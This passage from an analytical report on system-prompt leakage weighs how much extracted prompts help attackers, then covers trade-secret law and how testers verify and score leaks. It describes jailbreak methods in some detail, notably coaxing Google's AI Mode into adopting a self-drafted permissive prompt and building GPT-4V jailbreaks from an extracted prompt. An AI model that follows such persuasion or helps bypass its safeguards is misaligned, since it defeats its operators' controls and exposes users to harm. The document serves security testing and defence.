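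A fraudster who reads the rule learns about the exception and can claim to be preparing a talk. They can also see what the rule leaves out, since it covers explaining scams but not, for example, writing a letter that imitates a bank. They can then paste the whole prompt into their own account with the same model and practise there, so only the attempt that works appears in Larkfield's logs. OWASP's 2025 entry lists filtering criteria among the things a prompt may reveal, but it gives only a sample rule and doesn't explain what an attacker would do with it.

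### Mindgard's test of Google's AI Mode

Mindgard's *Feeling Lucky, or Liable?* (2026) makes a strong form of this argument, based on a test of AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Mindgard sells security testing for AI products. Its researchers asked AI Mode for erotic fiction, and it refused. They also got it to print its system prompt, partly by presenting the request as something other than a disclosure to a user. Then they asked it to help draft, as a hypothetical exercise, an alternative system prompt that allowed moderate adult content. The model refused at first but agreed after some reassurance, and several drafts later it stated that the new version was active for the session. From then on, it wrote adult content of the kind it had previously refused.

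Mindgard concluded that none of this would have been possible without first targeting the system prompt, and that companies should protect, test and monitor their prompts like credentials. It acknowledged that Google's stored prompt never changed, but argued that a session that behaves unsafely is still unsafe.

The test is decent evidence of a jailbreak, a category that Google's reward programme excludes. It is weak evidence that the extracted text contributed to the jailbreak, because Mindgard doesn't report trying the same persuasion without the text. Anyone can ask a model to draft a more permissive system prompt without having seen the real one.

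The prompt that Mindgard published also contains no rule about adult content. It tells the model to think silently for up to 32 tokens, link to good sources, adapt to the user's tone and end with a follow-up, and it defines a tool for image search. The refusal must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's training, a separate filter or a part of the prompt that Mindgard didn't obtain. The researchers can't have exploited the wording of a rule they hadn't read. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* says a leaked prompt is useful to an attacker because of the privileged information it contains, and this one contains very little.

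Mindgard also suggests that a model becomes more likely to break other rules once it has revealed its prompt. This is plausible, because the model's earlier compliance is part of the text it responds to. But then the harm comes from the conversation, not from knowing the prompt. An attacker who found the same prompt in a public collection wouldn't get this benefit, while one who got the model to break some other minor rule might. The comparison with credentials also fails, because a password is enough to open an account, while someone who has AI Mode's prompt still has to get the model to break its rules.

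### Attackers with and without the prompt

The comparison missing from Mindgard's account exists for GPT-4V, a much older OpenAI model that could interpret images but refused to identify real people in them. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted the model's system prompt, gave the text to GPT-4 and asked it to look for weaknesses and write a jailbreak. When a jailbreak failed, GPT-4 received the failed reply and tried again. They then tested the results on 100 photographs of well-known people.

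| Attack | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic jailbreak | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak developed from the system prompt | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The same with manual improvements | 99% | 82% | 54% |

Any real person's name counted as a success, even if it was the wrong person's. In English, the model named the right person 52% of the time before the manual improvements and 95% after.

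The rise from 0% to 59% overstates what the prompt contributed, because the generic jailbreak was a fixed message and the other jailbreak was refined through rounds of feedback. A fairer comparison ran the same procedure without the prompt. GPT-4 produced a working jailbreak within two rounds 27% of the time with the prompt (the paper gives 39% elsewhere) and never without it. Wu and colleagues don't say how many attempts these rates are based on, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

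One of their finished jailbreaks, which passes the photograph off as an entry in an animation contest, suggests how the wording might help. A safety prompt that the researchers wrote for a different model forbids identifying real people but allows identifying animated characters. Someone who had read a rule like that would know to present a real person as an animated character. They wouldn't need the exact words, though. Wu and colleagues thought that understanding what a prompt means might be enough for an attack.

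The closest recent test comes from Uber. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that checks each request to a chatbot, and each reply, against lists of permitted and forbidden purposes. Six AI models attacked it with different amounts of information: its general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, or the word-for-word list of permitted purposes. The attackers could retry failed attacks over several turns.

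The list of what is allowed helped attackers most, presumably because they could disguise a forbidden request as an allowed one. Knowing exactly which model they faced gave attackers no further advantage once they knew that a guardrail existed. Even when the most capable attacker had the list, the guardrail blocked more than 85% of the attacks. It blocked more than 90% in every other condition.

This is better evidence than Mindgard's that knowing the rules helps, but we can only roughly guess how much. The informed attacker succeeded less than 15% of the time and the others less than 10%, so the gap could be a point or two or more than ten. Pal and colleagues don't report how many attacks they ran. The attacking models also refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks because their developers had trained them not to, so a determined person with the list of rules might do better.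 The rules also belonged to a separate filter, not to the chatbot's own prompt. Uber published the lists for its test agents but withheld the guardrail's production prompt, partly for security reasons, so it evidently sees some value in secrecy.

Other experiments test narrower kinds of knowledge. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), injections that referred only to "the model" and "the user" succeeded 12.69% of the time. Using their correct names raised success by 4.1%, presumably percentage points, and wrong guesses lowered it slightly. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tests attackers who plant files in a workspace that an AI agent uses. Those who knew keywords from the agent's task could choose more convincing file names and generally did better, though each variant had only 15 trials. But the method of planting files seems to have mattered more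 than the attacker's knowledge, since attackers who knew the user's entire request and had watched the agent work did worse than less informed attackers who used a different method.

Knowing the system prompt can't help an attacker much where generic attacks already work. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), ordinary role-play jailbreaks worked on 90.6% to 98.7% of custom GPTs, depending on the category. Extracting the prompt first could have raised those rates by at most 9.4 percentage points.

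*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial filter whose maker publishes a recommended set of questions for judging messages. The researchers gave the same questions to general-purpose models and sent every system the same 100 harmful requests. When they added one sentence about why someone might make such a request, GPT-6 Astra let through 56% of the requests it had originally flagged, while Jev let through only 9%. The researchers point out that letting such a message through isn't always a mistake. They wrote the sentence to lower the filter's severity rating, but someone who had never read the questions could have thought of it.

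Attacks designed around the format of Jev's input got none of the harmful requests past it. Of the phishing emails it had flagged, similar attacks got 19% to 29% through. The difference probably has to do with how clear the rule is. Jev could check a request against a list of hazards, but recognising a phishing email takes an overall judgement of its sender, links and tone. Larkfield's rule about explaining scams "in detail" also calls for judgement, so it may also be easier to get round.

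### Learning the rules from refusals

As OWASP points out, attackers can work out many of a product's rules by using it, and researchers have automated the process. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a program that asks a model about sensitive subjects and supplies the first words of the answer, so that the model continues with a list of forbidden topics. The program then sends six requests about each new topic, keeps the topics that the model refuses and uses them to start the next round. This method won't work on the many chat products that don't let users write the beginning of the model's answer.

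In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) send messages to a guardrail, record its decisions and train a copy that makes similar ones. They concentrate on messages where the copy and the original disagree. An attacker can then practise on the copy and gain much of what they would from pasting a stolen prompt into their own account.

Refusals can be more informative than the system prompt, because they also reflect rules the model learned in training. Mindgard learned more about how AI Mode handles adult content from one refusal than from the whole extracted prompt.

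However, attackers can't always infer a prompt accurately from a model's replies. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) presents a model that reconstructs prompts from the replies they produce. In most of the printed examples it recovers the meaning but not always the exact words, and in one it produces an unrelated quiz question about sea monsters. The method in *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needs only about 230 queries per prompt, but it did worst on detailed instructions that restrict the output, which include many filtering rules.

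Knowing the exact wording therefore helps an attacker most when a rule has details that ordinary use rarely reveals. A fraudster will soon discover that Larkfield's chatbot won't explain scams, but they might send dozens of messages before they think of mentioning a talk at a school. Reading the prompt saves them that effort. Even so, a tester who finds the exception should report the exception itself, because the chatbot accepts a claim it can't check and anyone can make that claim by luck. The bank could publish a leaflet about scams for people who give talks and remove the exception from the prompt.

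### Secrets that lose their value once known

Some protections work only while attackers don't know them. Suppose Larkfield's prompt lists 40 phrases from current scams, and the chatbot has to alert staff when a customer repeats one, since the customer may be acting on a criminal's instructions. A criminal who reads the list can coach victims to use other words. As with the fraud threshold, the disclosure itself does harm, and a tester should report it even if the bank's other controls work.

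The prompt is a bad place for such a list. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest in which teams tried to protect a secret string in a system prompt while other teams tried to extract it. Attackers got past every defence at least once. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests with an attacker that learns from each round of replies. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, and GPT-5.4 disclosed its whole secret within ten rounds. That paper also promotes a company that sells such evaluations. Larkfield can keep its list in separate software that scans customers' messages. Criminals could still test phrases one at a time, but they couldn't extract the list from the model because the model would never have received it.

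A canary phrase is a distinctive string that a developer adds to the prompt so that software can recognise a leak if the string appears in a reply. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a version for products that search documents. The software checks the reply as the model produces it, and examines each stretch of text together with the one before so that it doesn't miss a canary split between the two.

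An attacker who knows the canary can ask the model to leave it out, but attackers may be able to evade detection without knowing it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested two detection tools, Vigil and Rebuff, which by default put the canary in front of the system prompt. Neither tool's default check detected any of the leaks, apparently because the model didn't treat the canary as part of its instructions and so didn't repeat it.

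Developers can also use secret markers to show the model where the user's text begins and ends. An attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in a message and make the text after it look like the developer's. The method in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) therefore picks a pair of markers at random from a fixed list for each request. Dorzhiev and Liu point out in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) that the list of 84 pairs is public and that a leaked pair stays usable, so they generate a new pair for every request. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because the marker becomes a key that the developer replaces before anyone can use a stolen copy.

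On Llama 3.3 70B, the new markers reduced the success of one disguised injection from 88 to 38 out of 100 attempts. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same injection's success fell from 45 to 38, which could be chance. These figures don't measure how much a leaked marker helps an attacker, because the injections were fixed texts and none used one. The new markers may be easier for Llama to recognise. When Dorzhiev and Liu told the model to repeat its markers, it did so in all 30 attempts with either method, but an attacker can't reuse a marker that works for only one request.

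### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies measures how much an extracted system prompt helps an attacker against current products. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know it exists and those who know its exact rule, but tests only the first group.

A better experiment would take several products, keep each product's model and settings fixed, and assign attackers at random to one of five groups.

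| What the attacker starts with | What the group helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No prompt | How well attackers do by probing alone |
| An accurate paraphrase of the prompt | The value of knowing the rules |
| The exact prompt | The value of the wording |
| Another product's prompt | Whether any plausible text helps as much |
| The exact prompt, which the model has just recited in the same conversation | Mindgard's idea that one broken rule leads to others |

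The products should include some whose rules exist only in the prompt and some, like AI Mode, that also refuse for other reasons. Claude and Grok would be poor choices because their makers publish the prompts, which attackers in the first group might already know.

Researchers comparing attackers should give each one the same number of attempts, because a large enough number can hide the advantage of knowing more. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tried six levels of injection on a small open model, 24 times each. The best level succeeded 50% of the time and the average was about 14%, so an attacker who knows which is best has a big advantage on the first attempt. If attempts are independent, that attacker almost always succeeds within ten, while one who picks a level at random each time succeeds about 78% of the time within ten and about 99% within 30. Researchers should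 therefore report success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and count the messages that attackers spend on probing. They could also run a separate test in which attackers may practise on their own copy of the model.

All groups should also pursue the same forbidden outputs, and the people who judge success shouldn't know which group an attack came from. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the rates measure different things. For example, Wu and colleagues' 59% would be lower if they had counted only correct names.

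A study would need roughly 700 independent attacks in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 15%. With 15 in each group, as in *APEX-Harm*, it could reliably detect only rises of about 40 percentage points or more.

If attackers with the exact prompt still did clearly better after 100 attempts, disclosure would meet OWASP's new condition of materially helping an attacker. If attackers with only a paraphrase did just as well, hiding the wording would protect a product only while they couldn't infer its rules from its refusals.

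## Prompts as trade secrets and as matters of public interest

A competitor may extract a system prompt to copy the product, and a journalist may extract one to learn how the company instructed the product to behave. Either can hurt the company without getting into an account or seeing anyone's data. The harm is then commercial or reputational, and it depends more on the company's market and public standing than on its software.

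### When a prompt is worth copying

The commercial value of a prompt depends on what a competitor would still need after copying it. A rival with Larkfield Bank's prompt would still need a payment system, a banking licence and customers, and it could easily write its own instruction to be friendly and brief. Vercel reasoned similarly when it stopped guarding v0's prompt.

The system prompt can be most of what makes a small product hard to copy. Suppose a consultant called Priya sells access to a chatbot that drafts grant applications for small museums. It consists of a model that anyone can rent and 900 words of instructions, which she refined over several months. A rival who extracts the instructions can offer the same service that afternoon, although Priya keeps her reputation and her existing customers.

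Marketplaces such as PromptBase sell prompts as standalone products, usually for a few dollars. The buyer pays for the text, so a free copy competes directly with the original. But every buyer receives the text, so the seller already depends on buyers not to share it.

Custom GPTs are the best-studied products of this kind. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023), Yu and colleagues attacked more than 200 within weeks of OpenAI launching the feature. They reported success rates of 97.2% for system prompts and 100% for creators' uploaded files. The files can be worth more than the instructions. If Priya had uploaded 50 successful applications, a rival would probably want those most. The models behind the GPTs tested in 2023 are now old, but Ogundoyin and colleagues found in a 2025 study that most of the custom GPTs they tested were still open to extraction.

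Neither study shows what a copied prompt is worth. To find out, researchers would have to build a product from an extracted prompt and see whether customers would accept it in place of the original product. Li and colleagues came closest by comparing how agents behave with the original and the extracted prompt, but similar behaviour in a test doesn't show that the owner lost a sale.

### What trade secret law asks for

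In the United States, the owner of a copied prompt can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Information counts as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also be valuable because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also show misappropriation, for example that a competitor acquired the secret by improper means.

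Larkfield's transfer limit fails this test if the bank prints it in its brochures. Priya's instructions may well have the required value, but she would struggle to show that she took reasonable measures if she never told the model, her users or her contractors to keep them private.

The law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is made by studying it. A soft drinks company can buy a rival's cola and analyse it. Chambers' *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026), written by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, suggests that a court could treat prompt extraction as reverse engineering. A court could also find extraction improper, especially if the terms of use forbid it.

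Even a clear ban in the terms of use might not settle whether extraction is improper under the statute. The statute's list of improper means includes breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but a user who has agreed not to extract a prompt hasn't obviously agreed to keep it secret. The list also includes misrepresentation, which might cover someone who opens an account under a false identity.

A tester's finding that extraction is easy is therefore relevant to two parts of the definition. It suggests that others can readily find out the prompt, and may suggest that the owner's measures were weak. The second inference is less certain because a reasonable measure can fail. Courts have traditionally looked for measures such as confidentiality agreements, restricted access and staff training. Chambers expects courts to ask more of companies with public chatbots, such as testing for extraction,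 logging conversations and recording how the companies respond when a model reveals something it shouldn't.

A test that extracts the prompt can help the owner in court, provided the owner acts on the result. If the owner ignores the report, a competitor's lawyers can use it to argue that the owner knew the prompt was exposed and didn't mind.

OWASP's advice not to treat the prompt as a secret is in tension with claiming it as a trade secret. A company can follow the advice and still protect its legal position if it designs the product to stay secure when the prompt leaks and also limits who sees the prompt. Public statements are harder to reconcile with a trade secret claim. If Microsoft sued a competitor for copying a prompt, the competitor would surely point out that Microsoft doesn't consider extraction a vulnerability. Microsoft could answer that this classification determines which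 reports its security team handles and doesn't give anyone permission to use the text.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

One lawsuit came close to testing these questions. OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that uses medical research to answer doctors' questions. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in a federal court in Massachusetts.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie, who lives in Canada, registered with a Florida medical professional's identification number. In November 2024 he allegedly sent the chatbot dozens of prompt injections. Some combined a question about a drug's side effects with a request for the system prompt, and one spelled the word "pr0mpt". He also allegedly typed "Haha pwned!!", which OpenEvidence reads as a taunt. But OpenEvidence also says that articles about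 prompt injection use the phrase, citing Willison's 2022 post, so Mullie may have copied a well-known example.

OpenEvidence describes attempts to extract the prompt but never states outright that the model revealed it. It alleges "on information and belief" that Pathway obtained some or all of the prompt and used it to improve its own product. Lawyers use that phrase for claims their client believes but can't yet support from direct knowledge.

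The complaint is more specific about secrecy. It alleges that only a handful of employees could see the prompt, that all employees signed confidentiality agreements, that the terms of use prohibited extraction, and that OpenEvidence had encrypted its code and trained the model to resist extraction. If true, these are decent evidence that the company took reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret. The registration check is the weak point. As Chambers notes, if an easily obtained identifier is enough to get in, a defendant will argue that access was not meaningfully restricted.

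OpenEvidence's complaint is less convincing about the prompt's value. The company calls the prompt a "crown jewel" and says it represents the model's underlying algorithms, which confuses the prompt with the model. It also attributes its success to a live supply of new medical research, partnerships with publishers and a model trained for medicine. Pathway wouldn't have gained any of these by copying the prompt.

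In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says the whole episode was a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope. The complaint leaves out the chatbot's replies, so it neither supports nor contradicts this. Pathway argued that the law doesn't cover a failed attempt. It also argued that OpenEvidence hadn't identified its secret, because OpenEvidence hadn't shown the court the prompt, even under seal, or explained how the prompt differed from those that other companies publish.

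According to Pathway, Mullie is a Canadian doctor with no US identification number, and he registered under his own name. Pathway accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of posing as a doctor to try Pathway's product. It also argued that anyone could have typed Mullie's questions into OpenEvidence's public version without an account. But according to the complaint, the public version used a model trained on less data and allowed two questions a week. At that rate, 24 attempts would take 12 weeks.

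OpenEvidence also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. In response, Pathway cited the US Copyright Office, which concluded in 2024 that this part of the law doesn't inhibit researchers who use adversarial prompts to get around a model's safeguards. That conclusion may matter more to testers than the trade secret claim, although it is an agency's opinion and not a court ruling.

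The court never resolved the trade secret questions. Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence withdrew it without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again, and that it planned to pursue its allegations in a separate suit against Doximity.

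In the Doximity suit, OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim from an amended complaint but kept claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Doximity's financial filings. The note also reports that in January 2026 the court dismissed a claim that the defendants had interfered with OpenEvidence's property. The available text doesn't explain why OpenEvidence dropped the trade secret claim, so the omission is weak evidence that the claim would have failed.

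OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). In October 2026 OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told a Massachusetts judge that they too had agreed in principle to settle (Manganis, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*, 2026). A tester therefore can't cite these cases as authority on whether a system prompt is a trade secret.

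### What disclosed prompts have shown the public

Companies may also want to hide a prompt because people would object to its contents. In February 2025, users of xAI's Grok found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without approval and the company had removed it. He also said xAI deliberately left its prompts readable so users could see what the company asked Grok to do.

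Users could hardly have learned this from Grok's answers alone, because a slanted answer might come from the training data or from chance. A written instruction shows that somebody at the company asked for the slant.

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and bypassed its review process. The company then started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. The security failure was the unauthorised change, not disclosure of the prompt. Publishing the prompts at least gives outsiders a chance to notice such a change.

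Outsiders can use published prompts to check a model's instructions only if the company publishes everything it uses. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Reporters checked the published prompt and found a plausible cause, a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line, but later mainly blamed a separate set of older instructions that a software update had brought back.

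Extraction can let outsiders check a published prompt against the one in use, as Zheng and colleagues did for a later version of Grok. The public would lose that check if companies could treat every extraction as an attack. The public interest is strongest for products that influence what millions of people read. It is much weaker for Priya's grant-writing instructions and hardly exists for Larkfield's fraud threshold, which would mostly help thieves if published.

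### What US agencies can ask to see

Governments have a similar interest when they buy AI products. An executive order of July 2025 requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, which tracks regulation, vendors can show compliance by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents.

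The guidance that followed in December 2025 doesn't require vendors to disclose the prompt. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or system, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency may request system prompts, among other things, if it needs more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model. These include system prompts added by a company that resells another developer's model.

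The guidance doesn't tell vendors to publish their prompts. It advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data. It gives model weights as an example of such data but doesn't say whether prompts also qualify. A vendor could presumably show its prompt to an agency under a confidentiality agreement and still claim it as a trade secret.

Without the optional request, the agency depends heavily on what the vendor chooses to tell it. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only "to the extent practicable". The guidance expires after two years unless the government extends it.

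### Recording commercial and reputational harm

A tester who finds that a prompt is worth copying, or would embarrass the client, should record this as a business risk, separate from the security severity. Severity measures what an outsider can do to the system or its users. The business harm from a leaked prompt depends on sales, competitors and reputation, which the client can judge far better than the tester.

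The two assessments can differ sharply for the same text. The second row below uses another invented instruction.

| Extracted text | Security harm | Business risk |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's grant-writing instructions | None shown | A rival could copy most of the product |
| "If a customer wants to close an account, change the subject to our savings rates" | None shown | Customers, reporters or a regulator may object |
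| Larkfield's fraud threshold | A thief can avoid a review | The bank may have to explain the disclosure to customers |

For Priya, the tester might write: "We obtained the full instructions in three messages. They gave us no access to data or restricted functions. A competitor could copy the wording in the same way, which matters if you consider it commercially valuable." The tester shouldn't declare that a trade secret has been lost, because that is a legal conclusion. It is more useful to record what Priya's lawyer would need to know, such as the terms of use, whether the model refused at first, and whether any software detected the attempts.

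The remedies differ too. Priya could forbid extraction in her terms of use and move her most valuable methods into software that never passes them to the model. Larkfield could try to hide its instruction about closing accounts, but deleting the instruction would be better, since customers can notice the chatbot changing the subject without reading the prompt.

A client may object that confidentiality is a security property and that it marked the prompt confidential before the test. The tester should then report that the product failed to meet the client's own requirement. That failure alone doesn't show how much harm disclosure could do, since an instruction to be friendly and brief isn't worth stealing even if the client marked it confidential.

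## How testers verify, grade and report an extracted prompt

A model can invent instructions that look like a system prompt, so a tester has to find out whether an extracted prompt is genuine before grading it or advising a client about it.

### Checking that the text is genuine

Invicti, which makes automated scanners, warns that its alert for prompt leakage may be a false positive and recommends that a person check it. Its Acunetix scanner comes with a similar warning.

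Escape's *Information Disclosure*, which documents another company's scanner, shows how false alarms can arise. The scanner sends a fixed list of extraction requests and confirms a leak if the reply contains stock phrases such as "You are" or "I am an AI assistant designed to". Escape reasons that a model wouldn't normally write these phrases in conversation. But Larkfield Bank's chatbot might well reply, "I am an AI assistant designed to help with banking, so I can't share my instructions." Under the rule as Escape describes it, that refusal would count as a leak. The rule would also miss a real leak in German. Escape attaches the full exchange to its results, so a person can catch the mistake.

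The simplest manual check is to repeat the extraction in a new conversation. Asking again in the same conversation proves little, because the model can copy its first answer from the conversation. If the product remembers earlier conversations, the tester should turn memory off or use another account.

Suppose five new conversations with Larkfield's chatbot all produce a $5,000 limit and a tool called send_transfer with the same three inputs. That is good evidence that these details come from the system prompt, because a model is unlikely to invent the same ones five times. Five versions of "be friendly and helpful" are hardly evidence, since most models describe themselves that way without a prompt. A tester who knows which model the product uses and can access it directly can send it the same requests with no system prompt. Anything that also appears in those replies probably comes from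 the model's training.

The tester should also vary the request, for example by asking for the instructions as a numbered list, in French, or from the third sentence onwards. Lines that appear in every version are more likely to be genuine. The request mustn't contain the answer, because a model asked "Isn't your transfer limit $5,000?" may simply agree.

Testers can also check whether the stated rules predict what the product does. If the chatbot accepts a transfer of $5,000 from one fresh test account but refuses $5,001 from another, the limit is probably real. Larkfield's scripted reply about other customers' accounts, "I can't help with that", is a poor test because many models refuse in those words anyway. The tester should run these checks in a new conversation, since a model that has just recited an invented rule may then follow it. A correct prediction confirms only that the rule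 exists, and the rule might come from the bank's server rather than the prompt.

In a paid assessment, the tester can ask the client for the real prompt. The client should supply what its software sent to the model in that session, because the stored prompt may be a template with blanks. The client can also plant a random code in the prompt before the test. If the code turns up in the tester's copy, at least that part of the copy came from the prompt. A researcher in a bug bounty programme usually has neither option.

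Some clients hand over the prompt at the start, which saves time and lets the tester look for stored passwords directly. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and communications regulator, includes this kind of inspection under data leakage, where it lists the system prompt as a component to test alongside the product's replies. It also lists the helpfulness of those replies, presumably because a chatbot can avoid leaks by refusing to answer anything.

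The report should state which checks the text passed, because "the client confirmed this text word for word" is a much stronger claim than "five conversations gave similar text". If the text seems to contain a working password, the tester should tell the client immediately and finish the checks later. The client can find out in minutes whether the password works, and the tester shouldn't try it without permission.

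### How the dispute affects the score

Once the text is confirmed, many testers grade the finding with CVSS. In version 3.1, the tester answers questions about how hard the attack is and what it harms. For an extracted prompt, most of the answers are easy. The attack works over the internet, needs no special conditions, doesn't require another user to do anything, and has no effect on integrity or availability. The tester then must judge how much confidentiality was lost, and the score depends on that judgement.

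| Loss of confidentiality | Score if anyone can use the chatbot | Score if the attacker needs an ordinary account |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Low | 5.3 (Medium) | 4.3 (Medium) |
| High | 7.5 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |

The formula adds one number for how easy the attack is and another for how much harm it does. For a chatbot that anyone can use, ease contributes 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. A low loss of confidentiality contributes 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41, and a high loss contributes 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The formula rounds the sum up to one decimal place, but a flaw that does no harm always scores zero.

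This explains why harmless prompts so readily receive a Medium rating. If a tester records even the smallest loss of confidentiality, the score jumps from 0.0 to 5.3, and almost three-quarters of the 5.3 comes from how easy extraction is. The formula has no score in between for a leak that is very easy to cause but barely matters.

*Confidentiality Impact to the Vulnerable System*, from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, defines low and high losses of confidentiality. A loss is low if it causes no direct, serious harm and either the attacker can't choose which restricted information they obtain or the loss is limited. It is high if the attacker obtains everything in the affected component, or restricted information whose disclosure does direct, serious harm, such as an administrator's password.

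The dispute about system prompts is largely about the word "restricted", and two people can apply the definitions correctly but reach different scores. Someone who accepts OWASP's advice will say that a prompt isn't restricted information, so an ordinary one scores 0.0, while a client who marked the prompt confidential will say that it is restricted and should score at least 5.3.

The prompt is only one part of the affected component, the chatbot application. This weakens another argument a tester could make for 7.5, that obtaining the whole prompt is a total loss.

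Another argument for a high score comes from the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, in which FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, says the base score should assume the reasonable worst case across the environments where the software runs. A prompt might contain a password, so the worst-case score is high. This reasoning makes sense for Open WebUI, because many organisations install it and their administrators write their own prompts. It is the best defence of the high confidentiality rating in that program's public entry. Larkfield's chatbot runs in one place and the tester has read its prompt, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

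In cases like Larkfield's, analysts following the CVSS 3.1 *User Guide* compare what the attacker could do before and after the attack, and score only the increase. A customer who extracts the $5,000 limit could already have learned it from a refusal, so there is no loss. A thief who extracts the fraud threshold gains information that was hard to get safely, so the loss is low. A stranger who extracts the key to the customer database gains every customer's records, so the loss is high.

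Professionals also disagree about how serious a leak is when no system prompt is involved. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) compares the scores that NVD and HiddenLayer gave the same flaws. For CVE-2024-24594, HiddenLayer rated the loss of confidentiality high, while NVD rated it low because the leaked information didn't appear to be sensitive.

A tester can avoid much of the argument by asking the client before the assessment which information in the prompt, if any, it considers restricted, and why. A client asked afterwards has an incentive to give whichever answer makes the report look better.

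### Default grades and AI-specific scores

Published default grades vary about as widely as the CVSS scores. A practitioner's guide, *LLM07 System Prompt Leakage*, rates the whole category High and says exploiting it requires only conversation. 0DIN rates extraction Low, and Microsoft doesn't count it as a vulnerability. Escape's documentation describes detection in detail but gives no severity.

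SecureFlag rates an exposed prompt as informational if it contains no secrets or security-relevant logic. The exposure is critical if leaked credentials, or access controls that rely on the prompt staying secret, lead to large-scale data theft or new privileges in a connected system. This range is more useful than a fixed grade because a prompt can contain anything from a tone instruction to a database password, although SecureFlag leaves the grades in between to the tester. Tanner also sees much lower risk in prompts that contain only general guidance, but notes that attackers can still learn something from them about how a product operates.

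Some specialists want scoring systems designed for AI. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, describes how the bounty platform Intigriti separates security findings, which it still scores with CVSS, from safety findings. In Barlow's example of a security finding, a chatbot uses an order-lookup tool without proper authorisation and returns another customer's order, which is an ordinary loss of confidentiality. For harmful or misleading output, Intigriti and the client agree on a severity table based on the outcomes the client fears most.

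A harmless system prompt doesn't fit neatly into either group, since reading it exposes nobody's data and the text itself isn't harmful. But Barlow's advice to reward the severity of the outcome and not the cleverness of the jailbreak applies to prompts as well. Extracting an instruction to be friendly is no more severe a finding if it took the tester three days and a clever cipher.

OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents. According to *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* by Lakera, which sells AI security products, AIVSS extends CVSS because a flaw that seems moderate can do far more damage when an agent has autonomy and tools and works with other agents. That justifies a higher score for a missing permission check in a powerful agent. It doesn't help much with scoring a leaked prompt, because the tester still has to decide how much the disclosed text matters. Raising the score merely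 because the agent is powerful could also exaggerate the severity of a harmless leak.

### A decision procedure

A tester can settle most cases by asking five questions about the extracted text.

1. Is it genuine? If the tester can't confirm the text, the report should say so and give it no severity.
2. Does it contain a secret? This could be a working credential, another person's data, or something like a fraud threshold that loses its value once criminals know it. The tester should report the disclosure and grade it by what the secret lets an attacker do.
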